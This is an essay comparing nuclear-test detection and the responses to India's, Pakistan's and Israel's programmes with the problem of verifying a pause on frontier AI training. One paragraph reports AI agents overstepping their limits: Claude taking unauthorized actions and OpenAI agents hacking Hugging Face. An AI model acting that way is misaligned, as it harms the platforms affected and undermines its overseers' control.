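# Why frontier AI has no equivalent of the nuclear test, and how doubt about defection changes sanctions, tolerance and retaliation

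## What a nuclear test made known, and what a pause on frontier AI would need to know

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device, usually to find out whether the design works. Governments have traditionally treated a state's first test as the moment it acquired the bomb. A frontier training run is the long computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. It happens inside a data centre, sends no shock wave abroad, and can look from outside like the data centre's ordinary work. Some researchers and AI companies want states to be able to pause such runs by agreement. How governments could respond to a state that broke or ignored the pause would depend on what they could find out. The nuclear test is a useful comparison because governments could learn so much from a single event.

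North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test on 3 September 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect waves in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive traces. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation) reports that more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of an event at 03:30 UTC. Analysts placed it in the area of the country's test site and soon revised its magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1. *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, from the Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR, used the lower figure to estimate the yield at 120 kilotons of TNT, eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

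### Five things governments learned from an explosion

A nuclear test showed foreign governments that a state had crossed the nuclear threshold. In *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, the political scientist Hymans (2010) says that one of the main advantages of using the test as a marker is that it leaves little room for political spin: "It is hard to argue with several kilotons of instantaneously released energy." Seismic waves alone prove that there was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, so confirmation can take longer. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, it took two weeks for a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, to pick up traces of radioactive xenon-133, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

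They also learned to the minute when the test had happened, and usually who had done it, because seismic data placing the explosion inside one country's territory left few suspects. They didn't have to rely on the tester's word for either fact. In February 2013, the CTBTO's member states had the station data before North Korea announced its third test.

The size of the explosion gave only a rough idea of capability. North Korea's 2006 test registered between 4.0 and 4.2 on the Richter scale, which *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* converts to between 0.5 and 0.9 kilotons, far below the 9 to 60 kilotons it lists for other countries' first tests. Hymans reads the result as a failed test by a state that did not yet have a working bomb. But estimates of a test's size can differ widely. The same paper lists India's first test, in 1974, at 12 kilotons, while Hymans puts it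 at perhaps 2 to 4. A successful explosion also doesn't mean that a country has an arsenal. Hymans notes that India still needed at least a year after its May 1998 tests before it could credibly claim a usable force.

The network also has a detection threshold. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put it at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. In Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here’s how we’d know*, a seismologist gave a more cautious rule of thumb of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and much less at an old test site that monitors have calibrated. A state could therefore hide a very small explosion, but it would struggle to hide one of the size that usually convinces others it has a bomb.

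The last thing that governments learned concerned one another. Each knew that the rest had seen the same event.

### Private, public and common knowledge

That last item matters because it changes what people can do together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class waiting for an instructor who will be late. If one student has had a message about it, the knowledge is private. If every student has had a separate message, they all know, but each may think she is the only one. A notice on the department's website makes the fact public, in the sense that anyone can look it up, but no student can be sure that the others have looked. If somebody then says it aloud in the room, everyone knows, everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. The class can now get up and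 leave, because nobody fears being the only one to go.

Intelligence about a weapons programme often reaches governments separately, without a public announcement. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2017) argue that governments often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations but hold back because disclosure could expose their sources and methods. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, they argue that publicity can also weaken the rules the enforcer wants to uphold, because it shows states that cheating is more common than they knew and makes them feel more threatened. This would give governments a reason to stay silent even if their sources were safe.

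An explosion took the choice away, as Henry Kissinger saw in 1969, when the United States was deciding what to do about Israel's nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Tests Are Not What You Think* quotes him as writing, "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." At a minimum, the United States wanted to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact. After failing to stop the programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, Washington later reached deals with them to prevent tests and public declarations. It must have thought that disclosure had consequences beyond those of possession.

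### The explosion as a legal line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made a nuclear explosion part of the legal definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), defines such a state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Hymans traces this wording to a consensus of the time. The first five nuclear powers had all tested before they put weapons into service, and deterrence theory suggested that any later one would have to do the same, because other states had to believe in a bomb to be deterred by it.

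Because of the cut-off date, a state could test a nuclear weapon and still not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, nobody could doubt what they had done, but the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* (1998) recalled that neither could have that status. It urged both to join the treaty, which they could do only as states without nuclear weapons.

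Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to manufacture or otherwise acquire a nuclear device, so a member that cheats breaks the treaty well before it tests one. Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the treaty does not define "manufacture". On their reading, a state can come within three to six months of a first bomb without clearly breaking the rules. A test therefore proved a violation beyond argument, but late, and until then outsiders had to infer the activity that broke the treaty.

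Before a test, analysts came to rely on estimates of a state's fissile material. A "significant quantity" is the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites, considers enough for a first weapon: 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Counting material gives earlier warning than waiting for a test, but it is more prone to error. Hymans describes how an American intelligence estimate of November 1993 gave a better-than-even chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons, based on plutonium it had supposedly extracted before 1992. Documents that North Korea handed over in 2008 reportedly indicated that it had extracted none by 1992. Analysts can also miss a weapon that exists, since a state can have the bomb and never test it. Israel is the standard case of opacity, which means possessing the bomb without a test,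 a declaration or official acknowledgement.

### Holdouts and secret defectors

India never joined the NPT, so its nuclear tests did not violate it. India is a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement to limit a technology and may develop that technology openly or in secret. A secret defector is a state that has accepted the limit and covertly breaks it. Under the NPT, this would be a state that had accepted Article II and the IAEA inspections of Article III while secretly building a weapon.

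Holdouts and suspected defectors raise different doubts. A holdout has openly refused to join, but outsiders may not know whether it is building anything, how far it has got or what it intends. With a suspected defector, they must first establish that there has been a violation. An odd reading at a declared plant could mean a bomb programme or a bookkeeping mistake, and accusing another government of a violation amounts to calling it a liar. Legally, other states can hold a member to the agreement it signed, but against a holdout they have to argue from danger or from a norm it never accepted.

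A member can also leave the NPT openly, since Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Levite and Dalton distinguish "breakout", in which a state abandons its commitments and rushes to build a bomb, from "sneak-out", in which it pursues one in secret. They expect sneak-out to take longer, but doubt that anyone could rigorously measure the difference at the time.

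### What a pause on AI would limit

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Training them takes many specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the large-scale computing that an agreement might cover as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

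Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and the total for a run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak in use × seconds of running time

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which an agreement bans a training run or requires monitoring of it. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A pause here means an agreement to stop training above such a threshold for a time. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, sets out a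 treaty that would ban large-scale training altogether. The reference case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, is less strict. The United States and China would declare every run above a threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it.

An outsider can estimate only some of the four quantities. Chips need buildings and electricity, so a large site is hard to conceal entirely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, although many legitimate data centres also use a lot of power. The chip count sets an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done in a given time. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model, serve customers or do permitted research, and Daley stresses that one cluster may do all of these.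 In this respect a compute threshold is more like the significant quantity of plutonium than the nuclear test, because it measures an ingredient.

An undeclared training run would leave other states unsure about almost all of the five things that an explosion made known. Nothing physical happens when a run passes the agreed number of operations, so the limit exists only in the text of the agreement and in the operator's logs. A developer can rent computing capacity in another country, which makes it less clear who is responsible, or spread a run across several firms so that no single part looks too large. Compute is also a weaker guide to capability than yield was. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and, as Daley notes, a model can gain abilities from extra computation at the time of use, without a new training run. The UN Scientific Advisory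 Board adds that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify. If a foreign intelligence service did find a secret run, the finding would not be common knowledge, and the service would have the usual reasons for keeping it private.

A breach of an AI pause may, though, be detectable earlier than a nuclear test. An explosion can be detected only once the test has happened, whereas a large training run lasts for months and needs chips, power and coordination throughout, so evidence can surface before the model exists. Daley cautions that detection "provides information, not a warning" if it comes only after the state has trained and copied the model.

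### The claim that an undetectable breach makes a pause meaningless

As of December 2026, no binding international pause on AI exists. The pauses that year were short, partial and self-imposed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, halted training in some environments while it added monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither company was keeping a promise to a foreign government. No state has yet had an AI pause to defect from, so any claim about how states would cheat on one, or how others would respond, is extrapolated from other fields.

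Those projections tend to be gloomy. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, but that a meaningful one would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, as Futurism reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* includes a passage in which the company conceded that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company also acknowledged an enormous incentive to defect quietly, because whoever continues could inherit the lead. Sceptics conclude that a pause is meaningless where nobody can detect defection.

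The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that a large breach would stay hidden, which is a technical question. The second is that restraint is worth little unless rivals share it. Baker and colleagues make a weaker version of that point when they write that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. The third is that detection is all or nothing, which is not how nuclear diplomacy treated it. In 1963, as Daley recounts, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, the two sides signed a treaty that banned other tests but left out underground ones. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that detection would not be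 enough anyway, since complying governments could not enforce a pause on a state that was large and powerful enough.

Whether the sceptics are right depends partly on which response they mean. Sanctions demand the most evidence. A government that wants others to share the cost has to show them who broke which commitment, and each has to expect the rest to act. It also has to weigh the risk of punishing a state that complied against the risk of overlooking one that did not. Tolerance means choosing not to punish a known or suspected violation. It requires no proof that would convince others, and secrecy may even help, because nobody is publicly demanding action. Matching defection, in which a state abandons restraint because it believes a rival has done so, requires only that belief, which can be false. The lack of anything like a nuclear test could therefore make sanctions harder to organise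 and retaliation easier to start by mistake.

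## Case histories with a test: India in 1974, India and Pakistan in 1998

India set off its first nuclear device under the Thar Desert on 18 May 1974. Schneider, the deputy head of the US embassy in New Delhi, cabled Washington that India's foreign secretary had telephoned to report a peaceful nuclear explosion. The foreign secretary added that India was committed to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and could not afford a military programme. Nobody disputed that the explosion had happened, but governments disagreed for years about how to interpret it, and so about whether India deserved punishment.

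### The explosion that India called peaceful

When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, foreign governments had known for at least two years that it could build one, but they lacked evidence that it had decided to test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified American papers, traces what they knew. In January 1972 State Department analysts warned that India might well succeed in hiding its preparations, because American intelligence was giving the subject only modest attention. That June a Japanese diplomat told American officials that India had decided to test and named the Thar Desert as the site, but they discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view. A formal US estimate in August put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and in January 1974 the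 US embassy in New Delhi thought an early test less likely than in previous years. Reviewers who later investigated the intelligence failure found that analysts had requested satellite photographs but had not asked the specialists to examine them.

The explosion settled whether India would test, but it started a dispute over whether India had broken a promise. India had made the plutonium in CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, and both suppliers had made peaceful use a condition. Further papers from the National Security Archive show that India had insisted before the test that "peaceful purposes" could include explosions. The United States had rejected that reading in writing. In a second cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider recalled a 1970 note telling India that Washington would not consider an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium peaceful,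 whatever its purpose. India was a holdout from the NPT, but on its suppliers' reading it had also broken its word to them. Seismographs could not settle the dispute, because a nuclear charge meant for digging a canal produces the same signal as a bomb.

The test was also a poor guide to what India would do next. In August 1974 American analysts thought it likely that India would launch a covert programme to make a few weapons. They were wrong, according to the National Security Archive, which dates India's basic decision to produce weapons to the 1980s. Yet Joseph Cirincione, a campaigner against proliferation quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said in 2006 that India had admitted testing a weapon design in 1974. Both accounts can be true, since India may have tested a design before it decided to produce weapons.

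Canada punished India at once by suspending nuclear cooperation and all other aid except food, fertiliser and an agreement to roll over debt, according to The Statesman. It then spent two years trying to negotiate stricter safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep civil nuclear material out of bombs. Canada formally ended the relationship in May 1976, after those talks had failed, according to Martin in *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*. By then the punishment had lost some of its effect because the Soviet Union had begun supplying what Canada withheld.

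Washington's reaction was mild. Kissinger (1974), then secretary of state, wrote the day after the test that it would be "highly unwise" to organise a worldwide reaction. American officials were to answer inquiries one at a time and in a low key. His first reason was that a campaign would antagonise India to no benefit, since the test must reflect a long-term programme. Officials also dropped a stronger draft statement, according to Frontline's *Kissinger and India's Bomb*. Schneider had warned two years earlier that a weak response would suggest American acquiescence if other countries followed India. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*, written after the test, partly supported this warning. Its drafters did not expect the explosion alone to prompt other states to build a bomb, but they thought it would make it easier for any that wanted one.

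Kissinger tolerated India's 1974 test because he judged that punishment would do the United States some harm and change nothing in India. Doubt was not a reason, since everyone knew what had happened and who had done it.

The news alarmed Pakistan much more. In *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), the State Department described Pakistanis as "profoundly shaken" and expected their government to review its own nuclear programme. In 1972, after losing a war to India, Pakistan had already decided in principle to seek a weapons capability. But as Rizvi notes in *Pakistan's Nuclear Testing* (2001), it acquired no new technology for that purpose until after the Indian test.

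A month after the explosion, Canada's foreign minister asked Kissinger how to stop other buyers of nuclear technology from doing the same. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974) records Kissinger conceding that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, and he evidently had no answer. South Asian Voices' *SAV Explainer U.S. Response 1998 Nuclear Tests* credits the 1974 test with the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975. Its members, all exporting countries, agree on common conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment. Because those conditions applied to every future customer, the most durable response to India's test restricted countries that had not tested anything.

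### A test that American intelligence missed

India did not test again for 24 years. In late 1995 American satellites picked up signs of preparations at the Pokhran test site, although Burr (2013) reports that the pictures were "as clear as mud". The Indian government reportedly backed away from testing after strong American pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a November 1998 briefing for the US Congress. The early warning had apparently given Washington time to apply that pressure.

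It had no such warning in 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office that March after promising to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Pakistan took the promise seriously, and in April its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to the leaders of the major powers that he feared a test. Indian leaders had assured visiting American officials that no change of nuclear policy was imminent, and the Americans passed this on in Islamabad.

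On 11 May India announced three underground tests that day, and on 13 May it announced two more. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later admitted "we didn't have a clue", and Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, said his department had learned of the tests from CNN. According to the Wilson Center, the team at Pokhran had laid out a football pitch and played almost every evening, which helped to disguise the work. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, quoted in DNA's *CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests and how*, attributed the surprise partly to American failure and partly to Indian secrecy. Pakistan had come closer to the truth by reading the BJP's public statements than Washington had with satellites and private assurances.

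### Sanctions that a detonation set off

President Clinton imposed sanctions on India two days after its first 1998 tests. He could act that quickly because Congress had already set the punishment in the Glenn Amendment, which it passed in 1977 (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000) and rewrote in 1994 as section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001) explains how the amendment worked.

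The law applied to any "non-nuclear-weapon state" as the NPT defined it, with a 1967 cut-off, so it covered India and Pakistan although neither had joined the treaty. If the president determined that such a state had detonated a nuclear device, he had to report this to Congress and impose the sanctions "forthwith". A device counted if it was designed to release more nuclear energy than one pound of TNT. The president could delay the sanctions for 30 days of continuous congressional session by certifying that imposing them immediately would harm national security, and Congress could use that time to pass a waiver by a fast procedure. He could not waive them on his own authority when he first imposed them, and the law set no conditions for ending them.

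Once the president had made his finding, the United States had to:

- end aid, apart from humanitarian help and food;
- stop arms sales, licences for arms exports and military financing;
- refuse government credit and loan guarantees;
- oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
- forbid American banks to lend to the offending government;
- restrict exports of specified goods and technology.

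On 13 May Clinton signed a finding that India, a non-nuclear-weapon state, had detonated a nuclear device two days earlier. On 30 May he signed the same finding for Pakistan. He did not use the 30-day delay in either case. No president had invoked the law before.

The sanctions required a finding signed by the president, which was easy to make because India had announced the tests itself and the law required proof of nothing else. Clinton did not have to establish India's intentions, the number of its weapons or a breach of any agreement. The Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan, had required a much harder judgement, because it made most American aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a bomb. A law like the Glenn Amendment for an AI pause would need an event that a president could certify within days. A training run that passes a compute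 threshold would be such an event only if the developer, an inspector or a spy reported it.

Applying the sanctions took longer than announcing them. No agency had written rules for the law, which nobody had used before, and the administration did not publish its full plan until 18 June. Regulators struggled with the ban on bank loans, partly because the Indian state was deeply involved in Indian banking.

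Other countries had no such law and decided for themselves how to respond. Japan suspended aid loans reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark took measures of varying severity. The leaders of the Group of Eight (G-8), which included Russia, did no more than criticise India at their summit in Birmingham that month. By June the group had agreed to postpone international loans to both countries, except loans for basic human needs. The postponed loans to India came to $1.17 billion.

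The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172 on 6 June (United Nations, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, 1998). The Council condemned both countries' tests and demanded that they carry out no more. It called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles to carry them, not to deploy any weapons, and to stop producing fissile material. It urged them to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without conditions and to resume talks, including over the disputed territory of Kashmir. It also asked other states to prevent exports that could help either programme.

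The resolution contained no economic sanctions. Russia's representative pointed this out and called the sanctions already in place unjustified. Neither country had joined the NPT, so the Council could not accuse them of violating it and instead based its case on the danger to peace.

India and Pakistan have complied with one part of the resolution. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) records that both have kept a voluntary moratorium on tests since 1998 and that neither has signed the test-ban treaty. The moratorium is weak evidence that the Council changed India's behaviour, because the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had said on 16 May, three weeks before the vote, that India planned no more tests.

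### Seventeen days in Islamabad

Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May, 17 days after India's first, and a sixth on 30 May. This is the clearest recorded case of one state matching another's defection. Pakistan had been capable of testing since the mid-1980s but had held back. It did not have to rely on suspicion, because India had announced its own tests.

Pakistan still took two weeks to decide to test. Within hours of India's first tests, Pakistan's leaders called in their nuclear scientists and told them to start preparing a test site at Chagai, in Balochistan. But Rizvi, who follows the debate almost day by day, finds that the government kept its options open until about 20 May. Some ministers urged caution. The army's commanders favoured testing but were unsure when.

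Clinton telephoned Sharif four times between 12 and 27 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests* reported that in the first of those weeks Sharif told him he could give no assurances. Sharif's government at first refused to receive an American delegation, and the army chief had to arrange the visit, according to General Anthony Zinni, a member of the delegation, in Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation*. Talbott, who led the delegation, offered large-scale financial and military aid and an invitation to Washington. Sharif replied that domestic pressure was "mounting by the hour", according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024).

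The offer looked less generous to Pakistan. Its main component was F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already bought, which the United States had withheld since 1990, when it cut off military sales under the Pressler Amendment. The administration promised to press Congress to repeal the amendment but could not guarantee success. Pakistan also wanted a guarantee of its security against a nuclear-armed India, which neither the United States nor China would give. Stephen Cohen, an American expert on the region, compared the offer unfavourably with the $4 billion in assistance that North Korea had received for capping its programme.

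The response to India's tests gave Pakistan little reason to wait either. Rizvi writes that within a week Pakistani policymakers had concluded that the world would not impose strict sanctions on India, and that the existing ones would weaken because India was too big a market. But Pakistan misjudged what the same sanctions would do to its own economy. Sharif's advisers either did not work out the effect or played it down, and officials dismissed independent economists' warnings as false alarms.

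Meanwhile India's new tone frightened people who might otherwise have argued for restraint. L. K. Advani, the home minister, told Pakistan to roll back its "anti-India policy" and hinted at raids across the line dividing Kashmir. The two armies began to exchange fire there more often around 20 May. A Gallup poll published on 25 May found about 70 percent of Pakistanis in favour of testing and 30 percent for restraint. Support for restraint rose to 40 percent when pollsters mentioned strict sanctions and to 48 percent with incentives such as writing off loans. Sharif and the army chief decided the same day to test.

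On the night of 27 May, just before Pakistan's tests, Pakistani agencies reported unusual aircraft movements across the border, which suggested an Indian strike on the country's nuclear sites. Nobody outside Pakistan could confirm the report, and India denied planning a strike. Some Pakistanis later suspected that the military had used the report to stop the civilian government from changing its mind, or that the government wanted another justification for testing. Pakistan's leaders had already decided to test, so the report probably did not cause the tests. But it shows how easily a doubtful warning can become part of a decision to retaliate, even when nobody doubts the event that prompted the decision, in this case India's tests.

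Rizvi says that before 1998 India and Pakistan each recognised the other's nuclear capability, and that this had been enough to deter both. India's tests then proved its capability openly, while Pakistan's remained a matter of belief. Munir Ahmad Khan, a former head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, argued that not testing would strengthen the impression that the country "might be just bluffing". Pakistan had to answer in public because secretly improving its arsenal would not have changed that impression, at home or in Delhi.

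Public opinion also made it hard for politicians to oppose a test. Benazir Bhutto, who led the opposition, privately told American officials that a test would be disastrous for the economy and for Pakistan's reputation, but added, "I cannot say these things publicly," according to a cable quoted by The Express Tribune. One alliance of parties had threatened street protests if the government did not test by 30 May. On 28 May, Sharif said on television that Pakistan had "settled the account" of India's blasts.

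It is hard to tell whether a better offer would have worked. Zinni called the trip a "mission impossible", and Feroz Khan, a scholar of Pakistan's programme, says the army and foreign ministry concluded after India's tests that they had no choice but to test. The Congressional Research Service suggests that scientists in both countries had only been waiting for political permission. On that view, India's tests gave Pakistan an opportunity, because the second country to test could hope for more sympathy. But Rizvi thinks Pakistan could have held back if it had received firm guarantees and attractive incentives.

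The two-week delay and the second Gallup question give Rizvi's argument some support. But another poll, in the magazine *Newsline*, found only 23 percent willing to accept American aid in exchange for giving up the nuclear programme, a larger concession than not testing. A binding security guarantee might have changed the decision, but more money alone probably would not have.

### How large were the explosions?

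The tests proved that India and Pakistan could set off nuclear devices, but the number of devices detonated and their power remained in dispute. The Congressional Research Service compared the official claims with the findings of Terry Wallace, a seismologist who analysed the signals from abroad.

| Date in May 1998 | What officials announced | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | Three devices, of about 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons | 10 to 15 kilotons, with no evidence of more than one explosion |
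| India, 13 May | Two devices, of 0.5 and 0.2 kilotons | No sign of an explosion; at most 0.1 to 0.15 kilotons |
| Pakistan, 28 May | Five devices, together 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons, probably from a single explosion |
| Pakistan, 30 May | One device, of 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

In every row, the announced yield is well above the measured one, and much of the detail came from governments that had a reason to exaggerate. Pakistani officials disagreed with one another, and the figures here for both of Pakistan's test days come from the scientist said to have conducted the tests.

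The biggest argument concerned India's claim to have exploded a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a far more powerful fusion reaction. Such a weapon has much more explosive force for its weight, which makes it valuable for a long-range missile aimed at China. An American official said that the device either was not thermonuclear or had not gone off as planned. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that most of the force had come from fission, but the commission's head at the time, R. Chidambaram, insisted that the device had a true second stage.

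The dispute over yield did not delay the sanctions, because both sides' estimates far exceeded the threshold of one pound of TNT. It also gave Pakistan no reason to wait, because India had a working bomb even by the lowest estimates. The actual yield mattered more to China and to anyone trying to judge whether India would need to test again.

### From sanctions to an exemption

The Arms Control Association recounts that members of Congress had called for immediate sanctions in May. By July they were making exceptions. American wheat farmers wanted to bid for a Pakistani order of 365,000 tonnes, but the ban on government credit was an obstacle. Congress exempted farm exports on 14 July, the day before bidding closed. A week later the administration, worried that Pakistan might default on its foreign debt, said it would not oppose new IMF loans.

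Pakistan suffered much more than India from nominally the same penalties. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1998), which records Sharif's visit on 2 December, his finance minister put the cost of sanctions at $12 billion over three years. The minister was asking for help and had every reason to choose a high figure, though Ahmed, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, also calls the effect on the economy devastating. Sharif told Clinton that India had forced Pakistan to test and that sanctions should have fallen on the country that started it. The Glenn Amendment made no distinction between a state that tested first and one that tested in reply. Clinton replied, "I knew the law would hurt you more", and said this was why he had lifted some of the sanctions.

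At the same meeting, six months after the tests, Clinton offered $350 million in cash towards the $501 million that Pakistan claimed for the undelivered F-16s. Pakistan could therefore still expect some compensation for the aircraft that Washington had offered as a reward for not testing.

Grimmett describes how the United States then eased the sanctions further. In October 1998 Congress let the president waive many of them for a year, and Clinton used the power on 1 December. A year later Congress allowed him to waive them indefinitely. By August 2001 the Bush administration and members of Congress were calling for the remaining sanctions to be removed, mainly for India's benefit. After the attacks of 11 September the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and that month President Bush waived the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries. Pakistan still faced restrictions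 for other reasons, including a military coup in 1999.

In June 1998 the administration said it wanted both countries to stop testing, sign the test-ban treaty at once and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons. When the sanctions ended, both countries had a moratorium on tests, but neither had signed the treaty. South Asian Voices describes India as content to wait for its isolation to fade.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first test, went further. Since 1992 its members had refused most nuclear sales to India and any other non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In 2006 Bush signed a civil nuclear agreement in New Delhi, and in September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule, allowing members to trade with it while it kept its weapons. Pakistan had also tested in 1998 but received no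 such exemption. Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistan's Choice* (2016) argues that India had gained standing since 1998 while Pakistan had lost it.

Certainty that India and Pakistan had tested helps to explain why the United States first responded so quickly. It did little to keep the punishment in place once farmers, creditors and then military planners wanted something else.

North Korea was treated more harshly and for longer. It announced its first test on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which obliged every UN member to restrict trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. The Council condemned the test that North Korea had "proclaimed" before traces of xenon confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. It imposed binding sanctions, which India and Pakistan had escaped in 1998, even though the explosion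 was weak and the device had probably failed. North Korea was probably easier to punish because it had once been a member of the NPT, from which it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and because it had no large market to attract foreign companies. It tested five more times, and the monitoring network detected every test.

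## Case histories without a test: Israel, South Africa and Pakistan before 1998

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all became able to make nuclear weapons without openly testing one. Pakistan did not test until 1998, and analysts still dispute whether a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a secret test. Foreign governments had to respond to intelligence reports, suspicious purchases and evasive answers rather than to an explosion. The United States knew a good deal about all three programmes, and its response depended heavily on who else knew and on whether it would have to admit publicly what it knew.

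### What it meant to "introduce" a nuclear weapon

Israel began building its nuclear site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that the United States did not work out the site's purpose until December 1960. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson then arranged yearly American visits to Dimona to check that Israel was not making weapons, but the Israelis were good at hiding their work. By late 1966 Israel had reached the nuclear threshold and decided not to test.

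Israel had promised since 1965 that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but it had never agreed with the United States on what "introduce" meant. In November 1968, when Israel was buying American F-4 Phantom jets, Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defense, tried and failed to make the sale depend on Israel signing the NPT. He also asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what Israel meant by "introduce".

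Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, describe two definitions of "introducing" nuclear weapons. Rabin, giving what he called a personal view, said that a country introduced them when it tested one or officially acknowledged having one. Warnke replied that possessing all the physical components was enough. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal and still keep its promise not to introduce nuclear weapons, as long as it didn't test or officially acknowledge them.

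President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point, and each government kept its own definition in the letters that completed the sale. In its letter, the United States counted physical possession as introduction and reserved the right to cancel the jets if Israel went that far. Washington could therefore punish Israel without waiting for a test, but American officials would first have had to establish that Israel possessed a weapon, and they could learn that only from intelligence.

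Warnke later told Cohen that Rabin's definition had convinced him Israel already had the bomb. His inference was reasonable, since a government without a weapon has little need to argue that owning one doesn't count. But it was not proof, because a government that only wanted to keep the option open might have said the same.

### The American debate of 1969

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. In February Warnke, who had stayed on for a few weeks, urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel, starting with a formal protest from the president. Laird agreed that the problem was urgent. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the region, thought Israel might be following a "last wire" approach, keeping every part of a bomb ready and leaving only the final assembly and testing undone. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such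 a bomb from a finished one.

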